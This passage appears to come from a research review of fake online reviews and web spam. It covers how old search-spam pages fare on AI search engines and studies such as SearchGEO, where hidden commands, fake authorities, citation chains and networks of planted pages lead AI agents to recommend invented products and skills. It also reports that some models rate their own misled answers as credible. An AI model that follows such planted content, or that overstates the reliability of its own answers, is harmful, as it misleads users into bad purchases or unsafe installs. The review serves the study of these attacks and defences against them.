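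Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during these campaigns, so the changes alone don't show what effect the reviews had. To separate the effects, He and her colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Because of when their campaigns started, 74 products gained few lasting reviews. Their sales rank, which rises as sales fall, went up by 22 percent, while the rank of products with better-timed campaigns fell by 16 percent.

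The difference between the two groups disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with an imaginary purge four weeks earlier or later, so it probably wasn't caused by the pandemic, which also began in March 2020 and abruptly changed how people shopped. This is good evidence that fake reviews increase sales, although sales ranks don't measure exactly how many units are sold.

After the fake review campaigns ended, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent. For products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of new ratings two months later were one-star. Some of these reviewers may have been trying to correct an inflated average, but that still suggests they got less than they had expected. These results count against some economic models, which predict that good products will buy the most fake reviews because they can keep the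 customers they win. Fake reviews would then be about as harmful as advertising.

### Losses to shoppers and honest sellers

For *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2022), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues built an imitation of Amazon and had a representative sample of 10,000 people in the UK choose among five equally priced products: one good, one bad and three average. Some randomly selected participants saw fake praise for the bad product, which made them more likely to choose it. The fake reviews caused an estimated loss of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. Teaching people about fake reviews beforehand reduced the loss by 44 percent.

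Frequent Amazon users were more likely to fall for the fake reviews, though most economists would have expected experience to protect them. Robert Metcalfe, one of the researchers, told Axios (*Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says*, 2022) that these users shop faster and tend to trust the site more.

In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) used a model of Amazon's market to estimate how sellers respond and what happens when shoppers stop believing reviews, neither of which an experiment with fixed prices can show. They combined data on products whose sellers bought reviews with measurements of how much shoppers trusted ratings, then simulated different kinds of enforcement.

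In the model, fake reviews hurt shoppers mainly by steering them to worse products. Fake reviews also make shoppers distrust honest ratings, which leads them to make other bad purchases. But sellers who can't rely on their ratings have to compete harder on price, and the lower prices largely make up for the harm from distrust. Honest sellers lose sales to dishonest ones. These conclusions depend on assumptions about how shoppers form their beliefs, so they are less certain than the experimental result.

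The model also suggests that Amazon loses in the end but has little incentive to act. According to UCLA Anderson Review, quietly removing fakes, as Amazon does, costs a platform more revenue in the short run than any other policy in the study, because the platform gives up the sales that the fakes bring in without making shoppers trust its ratings more. A platform would earn most by convincing the public that it polices fakes strictly while blocking only enough of them to be believed.

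### Proof of purchase

Requiring a purchase raises the cost of a fake review from almost nothing to $19.37 in the example of the $25 product. Links never had this protection, since nobody has to buy anything to create one, and a package of them can cost $6. A thousand fake reviews would cost $19,370, so a seller can't produce them in the quantities that link farms use, but sellers rarely need that many. The median competing product in He's study had 59 reviews, and matching that number would cost about $1,140.

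Proof of purchase protects better against attacks on competitors. A seller who plants a bad review of a competitor's $25 product has to cover the price, the tax and PayPal's fee, which total more than $27, and much of that money goes to the competitor. Any sales the competitor loses may also go to dozens of other products. This probably explains why the researchers saw Amazon sellers buying only positive reviews, while hotels on TripAdvisor seem to have attacked their neighbors.

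Sellers get around the requirement by refunding the price. Because the reviewer did buy the product, Amazon marks the review as a "Verified Purchase", which makes it more convincing. In the study, 98 percent of the reviews that Amazon later deleted had this label, compared with 96 percent of those it left up.

The "verified" label may still be somewhat informative. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) looked for patterns suggesting organized recruitment in a collection of Amazon reviews from 2023. About one in eight of the verified five-star reviews belonged to such a pattern, compared with nearly one in five of all five-star reviews. These figures are rough because some reviews in these patterns may be genuine.

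### Filtering and deletion

Review sites also try to recognize fakes from their wording, timing and the reviewer's history. In FOX6's *Massive database of fake Amazon reviews exposed*, an Amazon spokesperson says the company analyzes more than 10 million submitted reviews a week. The article also reports that a cybersecurity website found a server with more than 13 million records of dealings between sellers and fake reviewers, potentially involving over 200,000 people.

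Filters make fake reviews more expensive by blocking crude ones, so sellers want reviewers with a history and ask for long reviews with photos. But Brett Hollenbeck, one of the economists who studied the Facebook groups, told Nautilus (*How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*) that the people who write fakes have a strong financial incentive to pass the filter, so they write reviews that look authentic.

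Researchers have had trouble finding reliable examples of fake reviews. One team hired people to write false hotel reviews and found that these were less specific about the hotel's layout than real ones. But the writers had never visited the hotels, and Mayzlin and colleagues point out that a fake written by a hotel's own employee might not have this weakness.

Amazon seems to have targeted its deletions well but made them slowly. It eventually removed about 43 percent of the reviews of products in the Facebook sample, compared with 23 percent for competing products. The deleted reviews were longer and had more photos than the rest, so the extra effort sellers asked for may have become a warning sign. But half of the deleted reviews had stayed up for more than 53 days, while the median campaign lasted six days. As with short-lived spam sites, sellers had often made their money before Amazon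 removed the reviews. He et al. also found no sign that Amazon lowered these products in its search results.

### Networks of shared reviewers

Sellers can change what a fake review says more easily than they can find new people to write it. Those in the Facebook groups all draw on the same limited pool of reviewers, whereas an ordinary product's reviewers come from millions of Amazon customers. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) uses this overlap to look for products whose sellers buy reviews. Van Goethem and colleagues had traced private blog networks in a similar way, through the customers they shared.

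The researchers linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both, then measured each product's place in the network. The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient, which counts how many pairs of the products linked to a given product also share a reviewer. This number is low for an ordinary product, because most people who buy the same humidifier have little else in common, and much higher for products whose sellers recruit reviewers from the same group.

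The researchers had a set of products whose sellers were known to have bought reviews and a comparison set of competing products. They trained a program on 80 percent of these products and tested it on the remaining 20 percent.

| Information used | Review buyers caught | Other products flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 75% | 14% |
| Text of the reviews | 56% | 7% |
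| Images | 34% | 21% |
| All of these | 83% | 12% |

Shared reviewers worked only slightly better as a signal than ratings and timing. The stronger argument for the method is that it should stay effective longer. A seller can easily ask for shorter reviews or spread them over more weeks. To avoid shared reviewers, the seller would have to find people who don't work for anyone else, and people who join a review group generally want more than one free product. Reviewers could instead disguise themselves by reviewing many ordinary products, but that would take time and money. As in the test of TrustRank, the data predate the method's publication, so it isn't clear how well sellers would adapt.

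The error rates would be a bigger problem where bought reviews are less common. More than a third of the products in the study had them. In a category where only 2 percent do, 10,000 products would include 200 with bought reviews. A program that used shared reviewers alone would catch 159 of those and flag almost 1,600 others, so about nine in ten flagged products would have no bought reviews. The true figure might be lower, since the comparison products were close competitors of the products with bought reviews, and sellers may have bought reviews for some of them elsewhere. Still, a site shouldn't ban a product on this evidence alone.

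Another reason He and her colleagues oppose automatic bans is that a seller could buy fake reviews for a competitor to get it banned, much as site owners feared that bad links could hurt an innocent site's ranking. The researchers recommend lowering suspected products in the search results instead, which would cancel the gain from the reviews.

The method doesn't require known examples of cheating. When the researchers sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups, two groups with 3.4 percent of the products contained about 70 percent of the suspected buyers of fake reviews. This check is partly circular, because the program that identified the suspects also used shared reviewers. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* reports a more independent test of a related method that uses only public data. Researchers had separately seen reviewers being recruited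 on Facebook for the products in 87 of the 100 bursts of reviews that this method ranked as most suspicious. Regulators and journalists could therefore check a marketplace without access to its internal records.

### Legal bans

Fake reviews also carry the risk of legal penalties, but early penalties were small. In 2013, New York authorities fined 19 firms a total of $350,000 for false comments on sites like Yelp, according to MetroMBA's *BU, Harvard Professors Publish Research on Fraudulent Yelp Reviews*. The average was about $18,400 per firm, roughly what the restaurant in the Yelp example might gain in a year from an extra half star. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a seller of weight-loss supplements that had bought fake reviews on Amazon.

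An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including those written by AI. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative. Companies that knowingly break the rule risk civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, goes further by requiring sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. It had been investigating fake reviews under older law since 2020, and in 2025 Google and Amazon promised the authority that they would improve their detection and penalize the businesses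 and reviewers involved.

Fines deter only sellers whom the authorities can reach. New York can easily find a local restaurant, but many sellers are abroad. Among the products in the Facebook sample whose sellers the researchers could trace through US trademark records, 84 percent came from sellers in China. Closing the groups where sellers recruit reviewers also has limited effect, since new groups soon appeared whenever Facebook deleted old ones.

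The UK's decision to make review sites responsible seems better suited to this problem. Amazon can't escape a penalty by opening under a new name, and Gandhi and colleagues' work suggests that it has too little reason to remove fakes on its own. Whether either law has reduced the number of fakes is less clear. The estimate that one in eight verified five-star reviews looks suspicious comes from 2023, before both laws took effect, so it could serve as a baseline for later comparison.

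### Bias in honest reviews

Ratings would be misleading even without fake reviews. In a study that Resnick and colleagues cite, about half of eBay buyers left feedback, and sellers received negative feedback only 1 percent of the time. Many people probably left positive comments as a courtesy. Buyers who also sold things had another reason to be generous, since they might get praise in return. On other sites, people who loved or hated a product may be the most likely to review it, so an extreme opinion isn't good evidence of fraud.

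Honest ratings also depend on price. In *The Effect of Price on Firm Reputation*, Luca and Reshef (2020) found that raising prices by 1 percent lowered a restaurant's average rating on a large rating and ordering platform by 3 to 5 percent. For a restaurant with 4 stars, that is a drop of 0.12 to 0.2 stars. Cheap and expensive restaurants had similar ratings. Customers seem to have rated value for money, so anyone who used the stars to find the best food would often choose badly.

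Complaints on eBay were rare, so each one was informative. In one day's sales in 1999 by sellers with 5 to 20 positive comments, 0.7 percent of sales led to a neutral or negative comment when the seller had none before, compared with 2.5 percent when the seller had exactly one. Yet when the researchers gave some of Swanson's new names one or two complaints, buyers didn't pay any less, although the test had only 35 pairs of lots and could have missed a moderate effect. A more careful reader, whether a person or an AI agent, would give complaints more weight, but on a site that lets people post reviews without buying anything, this would also give competitors more reason to invent them.

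## Old search-spam tricks tested on AI search engines

Spammers developed link farms, cloaking and keyword-stuffed pages to fool ranking systems. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues published the most direct test of whether the same tricks work on AI search engines. They collected pages that had fooled Google, then checked whether AI search engines cited them. The engines almost never did, though the study's headline figure probably overstates their resistance.

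### A thousand pages that ranked on Google

Chen and colleagues ran 11,800 searches on Google and saved the top 50 results for each. About a fifth of the search terms concerned illegal or prohibited content, and the rest were popular terms from Google Trends between November 2024 and April 2025. Detection programs identified 1,602 pages that used one of five techniques, and the researchers kept 200 for each technique. The techniques were keyword stuffing, cloaking, link farms, redirection and "semantic confusion". Redirection exploits a flaw in a reputable site so that it forwards visitors to the spammer's page. Semantic confusion mixes an illicit advertisement into copied, legitimate text.

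The researchers took their detection methods from older research. To detect cloaking, they used the method from Wang, Savage and Voelker's *Cloak and Dagger*, fetching each page once as Google's crawler and once as an ordinary visitor. They also checked 100 flagged pages per technique by hand. The redirection program had correctly flagged 99 of its 100 pages, but the semantic confusion program had correctly flagged only 77. At that error rate, about 46 of the benchmark's 200 semantic confusion pages were mislabeled.

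The researchers then gave each page's search term to nine AI search engines, three times each. Four were commercial products, and five were open-source programs that the researchers ran themselves. They counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the spam page, which is a weaker outcome than endorsing it.

### Where the pages dropped out

The study divides an AI search engine's work into three phases. The understanding phase blocks a page if the engine decides not to search. The retrieval phase blocks it if the engine searches but doesn't find the page, and the summarizing phase blocks it if the engine finds the page but doesn't cite it. On average, the phases blocked 15.7, 98.2 and 85.2 percent of the pages that reached them. Of 1,000 spam pages, about 843 would therefore get as far as a search, 15 would be retrieved and 2 would be cited:

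0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 = 0.0022

The engines cite 0.22 percent of the pages, so the three phases together block 99.78 percent. Retrieval accounts for most of the blocking. The engines would cite about 12 percent of the pages if retrieval let everything through, but only 0.27 percent if they always searched.

| Engine | Didn't search | Searched but didn't find the page | Found but didn't cite it | Approximate citations per 1,000 pages |
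|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75.8% | not observed | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini | 16.3% | not observed | 99.8% | 2 |
| Perplexity | 4.6% | 98.2% | 64.7% | 6 |
| Komo | 4.2% | 94.9% | 67.3% | 16 |
| Open WebUI | 8.1% | 96.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Khoj | 30.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 0 |
| Storm | 0% | 99.8% | 50.0% | 1 |
| Perplexica | 0% | 100% | – | 0 |
| GPT Researcher | 1.4% | 95.5% | 100% | 0 |

The last column is the product of each engine's own rates. It totals about 25 citations, 22 of them by Komo and Perplexity. Semantic confusion accounts for roughly 15 of the 25, though the detection program may have mislabelled some of those pages. No engine cited a keyword-stuffed page.

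The averages are less reliable than they look. The researchers couldn't see which pages ChatGPT and Gemini retrieved, and the average comes to 98.2 percent only if both count as having blocked everything. The other seven engines average 97.7 percent. Storm's 50 percent in the summarizing phase is based on about two pages.

### Why rewriting a query defeats spam

Eight of the ten AI search products that Chen and colleagues examined clearly rewrite the user's question before they search. This makes it less useful for a spammer to tune a page to one exact phrase. Suppose the dishonest antivirus vendor fills a page with "free antivirus download no card needed 2025". Few legitimate pages contain that phrase, so the vendor's page may rank well for it. If the engine searches for "best free antivirus software" instead, the repeated phrase no longer matches the query, and the page has to compete with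 established computer magazines.

To test this explanation, the researchers sent the rewritten queries to ordinary Google. It returned the original spam page for fewer than 2 percent of them, but for 9.5 percent of those in which less than a tenth of the text had changed. Most of this effect came from changes in wording rather than meaning. Google returned the page for only 1.5 percent of the rewritten queries that meant almost the same as the original but differed in a fifth to a half of their text.

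Honest pages seem to keep their rankings better after small changes. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's". Google's ordinary results before and after the edit scored 0.74 for similarity, where 1 means identical rankings. Running the same query twice scored 0.86.

This comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues don't report rerunning the original queries on Google as a control, and some of the spam pages may have dropped out of Google in the meantime. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, repeated their searches after about two months and found that Google's two sets of results had only 45 percent of their links in common. Spam pages probably disappear from the results faster than most pages.

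A spammer can also write for the meaning of a question instead of its wording. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that plants false documents in the collection a language model searches. Documents built around one version of a question still reliably turned up for five rewordings of it. However, the experiment used fixed collections, in which a new page doesn't have to outrank established websites.

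### How much of the 99.78 percent is resistance to spam

Every page in the benchmark had ranked on Google, so Google's blocking rate was zero by design and any other system was bound to do better. The test therefore can't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that AI search engines "significantly outperform" traditional ones at resisting spam. If they had instead collected spam that Perplexity cited and tested it on Google, Google would probably have looked resistant too.

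Honest pages selected in the same way would also have mostly failed. Kirsten and colleagues found that more than 40 percent of the links in Google's AI Overviews weren't among Google's top 100 ordinary results. An Overview with nine links would therefore include at most about five of the top 50 results, so about nine in ten pages drawn evenly from the top 50 would be missing, whether or not they were spam. The benchmark didn't test AI Overviews, but this suggests comparing the 98.2 percent for retrieval with roughly 90 percent rather than zero. The remaining difference could reflect real filtering, or the spam pages could have been concentrated near the bottom of the top 50.

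Even switching between ordinary search engines has this effect. Grossman and colleagues found less overlap between Google and Bing than between Google and its AI Overviews. Ranking fiftieth on Google was also of little use to the spammer, since very few clicks go to results beyond the first page.

ChatGPT cited none of the spam pages, but it didn't search for 75.8 percent of the queries. In about three in ten of those cases it refused on safety grounds, and in the rest it treated the search term as a statement that didn't require a search. Only about 242 pages therefore had any chance of being cited, and an engine that cites 1 percent of such pages would have about a 9 percent chance of citing none. Neither reason is likely to protect someone who asks which antivirus program to install, because the question is legal and the answer depends on current information.

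Perplexica and Khoj had the best retrieval scores apart from Storm's. But Chen and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the links these two programs returned were unreliable because the programs had invented addresses, which excludes honest pages as well as spam.

The summarizing phase filtered out spam well partly because much of it was openly illicit. For searches on illegal terms, 11 percent of the pages that Open WebUI retrieved were illicit, but only 0.2 percent of those it cited were. The researchers attribute this to the models' training to avoid violence, pornography and other harmful material. Such training would not catch a misleading comparison of legal antivirus programs.

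The models are also old, dating from 2024. The researchers used gpt-4o-mini for ChatGPT and all the open-source programs, and gemini-1.5 for Gemini. Newer models may be better at recognizing spam, but they may also search more often, so a new test might find more spam or less.

### Test sites written for AI search

Chen and colleagues then tried techniques designed for AI search. They put up 450 small blog sites, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product. They used nine types of page, with 50 sites for each. One type was plain, one used semantic confusion, and the other seven used new techniques.

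The technique closest to traditional spam was "rewritten-query stuffing", in which a language model predicts how an engine will rephrase the question and the page repeats the predicted wordings. "Segmented text" halved the average paragraph length, a change an honest editor might also make. The other five techniques added images, internal links, subheadings, a question-and-answer format or more description of the product.

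The researchers told each engine to search only the researchers' own domain and recommend a product from it, and they repeated the request ten times. This kept the fake pages away from real users, but it also meant the pages competed only with each other. ChatGPT's and Gemini's models refused to open the pages, which left seven engines.

Each published percentage is a page type's share of all the successes on one engine, not its success rate. By chance alone, each type would get 11.1 percent. The paper doesn't give the counts, so the last column below shows the smallest totals that fit its percentages.

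| Engine | Plain pages | Rewritten-query stuffing | Segmented text | Total citations, all nine types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0% | 25% | 38% | 8 |
| Komo | 2% | 27% | 41% | 41 |
| Khoj | 15% | 16% | 22% | 85 |
| Storm | 14% | 16% | 8% | 221 |
| Perplexica | 19% | 0% | 52% | 31 |
| GPT Researcher | 0% | 24% | 59% | 37 |

The seventh engine, Open WebUI, retrieved some of the pages but cited none. On Perplexity, text segmented into short paragraphs got three of the eight citations. If eight citations fell at random among nine page types, at least one type would get three or more about 40 percent of the time. The evidence that short paragraphs help is stronger across engines, since segmented text had the largest share on four of the other six, but on Storm it did worse than plain pages.

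According to the paper's abstract, rewritten-query stuffing and segmented text "double the manipulation rate compared to the baseline". This means that an engine picked these types of page about twice as often as plain ones when choosing among the researchers' own pages. That overstates the effect of rewritten-query stuffing, which received about 1.4 times as many citations as plain pages. The implied counts add up to 51 citations for plain pages, 72 for rewritten-query stuffing and 95 for segmented text. On the open web, if a plain page had a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching an answer, doubling that chance would raise it to only 2 in 100,000.

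The researchers had told the engines to search only the test sites, so results from those sites can't show that pages written for AI search get past the retrieval phase that stops older spam. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, a report by the security company Netcraft, and *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) both cite the study as evidence that such pages do.

Other experiments suggest that tailoring text to AI systems can work. *GEO-Bench* (2026) tested ten legitimate ways of rewriting a page for rankers built on language models. Six improved the page's rank, while the other four, including using simpler language and adding technical terms, barely helped.

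*Agent Skill Security* (2026) examined searches for "skills", add-ons that an AI agent can look up and use. Crude keyword stuffing succeeded 12 percent of the time, compared with a 32 percent retrieval rate for honest skills, because the extra words obscured what the text was about. Flooding the search with copies of a skill succeeded 42 percent of the time, or 92 percent when attackers used a language model to tailor the copies.

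### Tests on newer systems

Nobody appears to have rerun the 1,000-page benchmark on the AI search engines of late 2026. The closest newer tests measure something different.

In June 2026, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity nearly 3,000 questions about how to reach the websites of large banks and retailers. It found malicious links in 1.7 percent of the answers. This doesn't contradict the 0.22 percent from the benchmark, which is the share of spam pages that get cited, not the share of answers that cite spam. An engine could block 99.78 percent of spam pages and still give many bad answers if spammers published enough of them. (Netcraft sells protection against such sites, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.)

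In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) looked for cloaking aimed at AI agents. In October 2026 they fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites, identifying themselves once as an ordinary browser and once as each of several AI agents. Many sites refused the agents, but only four showed them text that was addressed to AI systems and not shown to browsers. One was a major news publisher, which served a bank's sponsored copy to AI agents but not to browsers or Google's crawler. Such cloaking therefore seems rare on popular sites, though a spammer would be more likely to use an obscure one.

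### Old techniques and the spam business

The benchmark leaves out much of what spammers now sell, including expired domains, rented space on trusted sites and mass-produced reviews. Its link farms are the any-subdomain kind that Du and colleagues studied, so it also leaves out private blog networks.

Some of these methods seem to influence AI answers. James Brockbank, who runs the marketing agency Digitaloft, found ChatGPT recommending businesses based on hacked sites and expired domains, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites*. His evidence comes from personal testing, so it can't show how often this happens. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos of 712 queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detector classified about 16 percent of the cited sources as AI-generated. Such detectors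 make mistakes, and not all of those pages are spam, but AI search engines evidently don't exclude AI-generated pages as a class.

Chen and colleagues' results show that pages built to fool Google rarely reached the answers of early AI search engines. But spammers whose pages stop working can make different ones, as they did after each change at Google, and some have already started doing so. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of underground forums, quotes a user who got an AI system to answer questions about a niche topic using the user's own YouTube videos for more than 30 percent of its sources. The user said this hadn't brought in any traffic yet but could be valuable to someone who knew what to do next.

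## Experiments with web content written to mislead AI agents

Pages that spammers build to fool Google rarely reach AI answers, which gives spammers a reason to write for the language model instead. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well this works by showing AI systems invented products, fake studies and planted forum comments. Publishing such material would mislead real people, so most of these researchers simulated the search and inserted the false content into its results. Their experiments therefore measure how an agent responds to false evidence much better than how often it would encounter such evidence.

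### From visibility to manipulation

Aggarwal and colleagues named generative engine optimization in 2024. They showed that edits such as adding citations, quotations and statistics to a page, or making its tone more authoritative, can make an AI search engine more likely to use it. These edits can be honest, but a vendor can also invent the statistics. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation from optimization by intent rather than mechanism.

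In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested openly manipulative pages on commercial systems. They put up 50 small web pages about fictional cameras, books and news outlets, then asked Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot to look them up and make a recommendation. Bing Copilot at first recommended a fictional camera 34 percent of the time and a real one, from a brand such as Nikon, 58 percent of the time. After the researchers added manipulative text to the fictional camera's page, Bing Copilot recommended that camera 59 percent of the time.

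Much of that text consisted of commands to the model, which makes it prompt injection. The researchers also had GPT-4 and Claude 3 choose among news plugins, add-on tools whose suppliers write their own descriptions. Ordinary praise in a description made little difference, but wildly exaggerated claims about a plugin or its competitors could get that plugin chosen without an explicit command. This was an early sign that blocking injected commands wouldn't be enough to stop manipulation.

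Nestaas and colleagues also found that Bing Copilot sometimes read pages ranked so low that few people would have clicked on them. When they asked it about popular topics, it read at least one page ranked below tenth on Bing in half of the searches.

### When every seller manipulates

Nestaas and colleagues describe competition between manipulative sellers as a prisoner's dilemma: each party gains by cheating whatever the others do, but if all of them cheat, they all end up worse off than if nobody had. They had each system choose among four fictional products and varied how many of the products' pages contained manipulative text, from none to all four.

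Their charts give a number for each additional manipulator. The paper doesn't define these numbers, but they appear to be the change in a product's recommendation rate, in percentage points, when its seller starts manipulating too:

| Competitors already manipulating | Bing Copilot | Perplexity (default) | Perplexity (Mistral Large) | Perplexity (Claude 3 Opus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +18 | −5 |
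| 1 | +32 | +26 | +29 | +17 |
| 2 | +28 | +41 | +28 | −7 |
| 3 | −16 | −5 | −32 | −99 |

If so, a seller with one manipulative competitor gains on every system by manipulating too. But the first seller to manipulate gains nothing on three of the four systems, and the last honest seller always loses by starting to manipulate. With Bing's numbers, three sellers would manipulate and the fourth would do best to stay honest. This pattern isn't a true prisoner's dilemma, and it conflicts with the researchers' statement that sellers have an incentive to attack however many others already do.

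The first seller to manipulate the systems may still have a motive that the table doesn't show, because its competitors lose recommendations even if its own rate stays the same. The researchers were also right to warn about the collective result, because the systems recommended the sellers' products less often when every seller manipulated than when none did.

Whether manipulation spreads depends partly on how the model responds to it. A fall of 99 points means Claude 3 Opus must have recommended the last honest product almost every time, then almost never once its seller manipulated too. In the plugin test, Claude 3 Opus also chose a neutral news plugin, or none, once several suppliers made extreme claims. A model that penalizes manipulation gives honest sellers an advantage. These models are now old, though, and Microsoft added protections to Bing after the researchers reported the problem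 in March 2024.

### False evidence against thirteen models

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* reports SearchGEO, a much larger test from June 2026. The researchers prepared 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, including some about antivirus programs and password managers. For each question, they invented a product or service for an attacker to promote.

The 13 models searched Google through a program that replaced either the first or the first three of ten results with fakes. The models could search again, and searches that strayed from the original topic returned only real results. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fakes, using true background facts and making false claims only about the invented product. The researchers then edited them to remove signs of machine writing.

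Each model answered every question once with no fakes and once with each of six kinds of manipulation:

- **Hidden command:** text that human visitors can't see orders the agent to favor the product.
- **Hidden claim:** text in the same invisible places makes a false factual statement about the product.
- **Misleading snippet:** the page's snippet praises the product, but the page itself never mentions it.
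- **Fake authority:** one source that looks institutional or expert recommends the product.
- **Fake consensus:** three sources of different types recommend it without referring to each other.
- **Citation chain:** a fake authority recommends it, a review cites the authority, and a forum thread cites both.

This made 308 cases per model, 264 of which contained manipulation. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer recommended the invented product, even with a general caution such as "consult a professional". No model recommended an invented product when all the results were real. The table shows seven of the 13 models and leaves out misleading snippets, which succeeded 1.2 percent of the time.

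| Model | All attacks | Hidden command | Hidden claim | Fake authority | Fake consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 2.3% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 0% | 4.5% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 0% | 2.3% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
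| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

Hidden commands worked twice in 572 attempts, while citation chains worked more than 200 times. The researchers think this is because safety training teaches models to recognize and refuse instructions in web content, and a fake study contains no instruction to refuse. The difference was clearest with Gemini 3 Flash, where text in the same hidden parts of a page worked once in 44 cases when it was a command and eight times when it was a false claim.

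Each percentage for a single kind of attack comes from 44 cases, so one case changes it by 2.3 points and small differences mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures, but its true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. The differences between the strongest and weakest models are far too large to be due to chance.

The resistant models seem to have avoided manipulation in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the fakes as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining sources. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per case on average, and the researchers suspect that it relied on what it had learned in training. More searching does not by itself protect a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times per case, more than any other model, but still recommended the invented product in 9 percent of the manipulated cases.

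People who use cheaper models may get less protection without knowing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 33 times, while the larger Claude model never failed. But Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in about 20 cases that each of the two Flash models got right, even though it did better than them overall.

Results for the invented products also varied by market. Across all the models, citation chains succeeded in 66 percent of cases about consumer technology and 18 percent of those about finance.

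These rates exclude answers that moved towards the attacker's claim without recommending the product. Among unsuccessful citation chains, 15 percent still shifted the answer substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave eight such answers, although it scored zero. Asking a model to check its own work may not reveal the problem. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, models rated their own misled answers about consumer technology 0.61 on average, while an independent judge that didn't know about the attack rated them 0.30.

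One weakness in the design is that GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fakes, took the test and judged the answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite some of the fakes and regrade some of GPT-5.4-mini's answers. The new fakes changed at most one result, and the two models' grades matched on every regraded answer. These results make serious favoritism unlikely, though neither check covered the whole test.

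### Agreement between sources

SearchGEO then tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of fake sources. Fake consensus succeeded in 39 percent of cases with one source, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Citation chains followed the same pattern. Repeating a single fake authority two or three times barely changed the success rate. Moving the three fake sources to the middle or bottom of the results made no statistically significant difference.

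Gemini 3 Flash evidently gave more weight to a claim when more sources appeared to support it independently, which is sensible if the sources are independent. But it did not detect that one party had written all three pages. The theorem about false identities predicts this weakness for any rule that treats participants alike. The manipulation could also take little work, because it required three pages where a link farm may need a thousand. However, the experiment placed those pages directly in the top ten, so they didn't have to earn their ranking, and it tested this effect on only one model.

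A group of pages can also influence what an agent reads next. In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) built small networks of linked pages around fictional products. Each network had an entry page that resembled a buying guide and supporting pages that resembled official sites, reviews, expert articles, news reports, forum threads and social media posts. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.6 could run up to five searches and open up to five pages before answering a shopping question. The models recommended the product more often when they encountered a network than when they encountered a single optimized page.

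An agent that searches for an unfamiliar product's name to see what others think may not find any independent opinions. If a vendor has just invented an antivirus brand, nobody else has written about it, so the search may return only the vendor's own pages. Ye and colleagues reproduced this by answering searches for a fictional product's name with pages from its network, which gave the agent more false evidence when it checked.

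Manipulators can also adapt their text to the competition. Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, trained a small language model to rewrite search snippets so that another model would select them. The training worked only when the rewriter was given the competing snippets as well as its own. Selection therefore seems to depend on how a source compares with the others. Students in the ranking competitions similarly succeeded by imitating earlier winners. But the selector in most of these tests was GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that picked three results from a list, so the finding may not apply to an agent that opens pages and searches again.

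### Recommending software to install

SearchGEO also tested recommendations that an agent could act on immediately. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can install skills (add-ons) to do new kinds of work. The study asked models which skill to install for ten high-stakes tasks, such as running payroll or trading, and gave them three fake sources recommending an invented skill.

GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill and gave the command to install it in all ten cases, although it had failed in only two of the 264 cases in the main test. Its reliance on memory may explain the difference. A model that already knows the established antivirus brands can ignore an unfamiliar one, but it may know nothing about a new assistant's add-ons. The newer GPT-5.5 was not meaningfully better, accepting 16 invented skills in 18 cases across three skill ecosystems, compared with 17 for GPT-5.4-mini.

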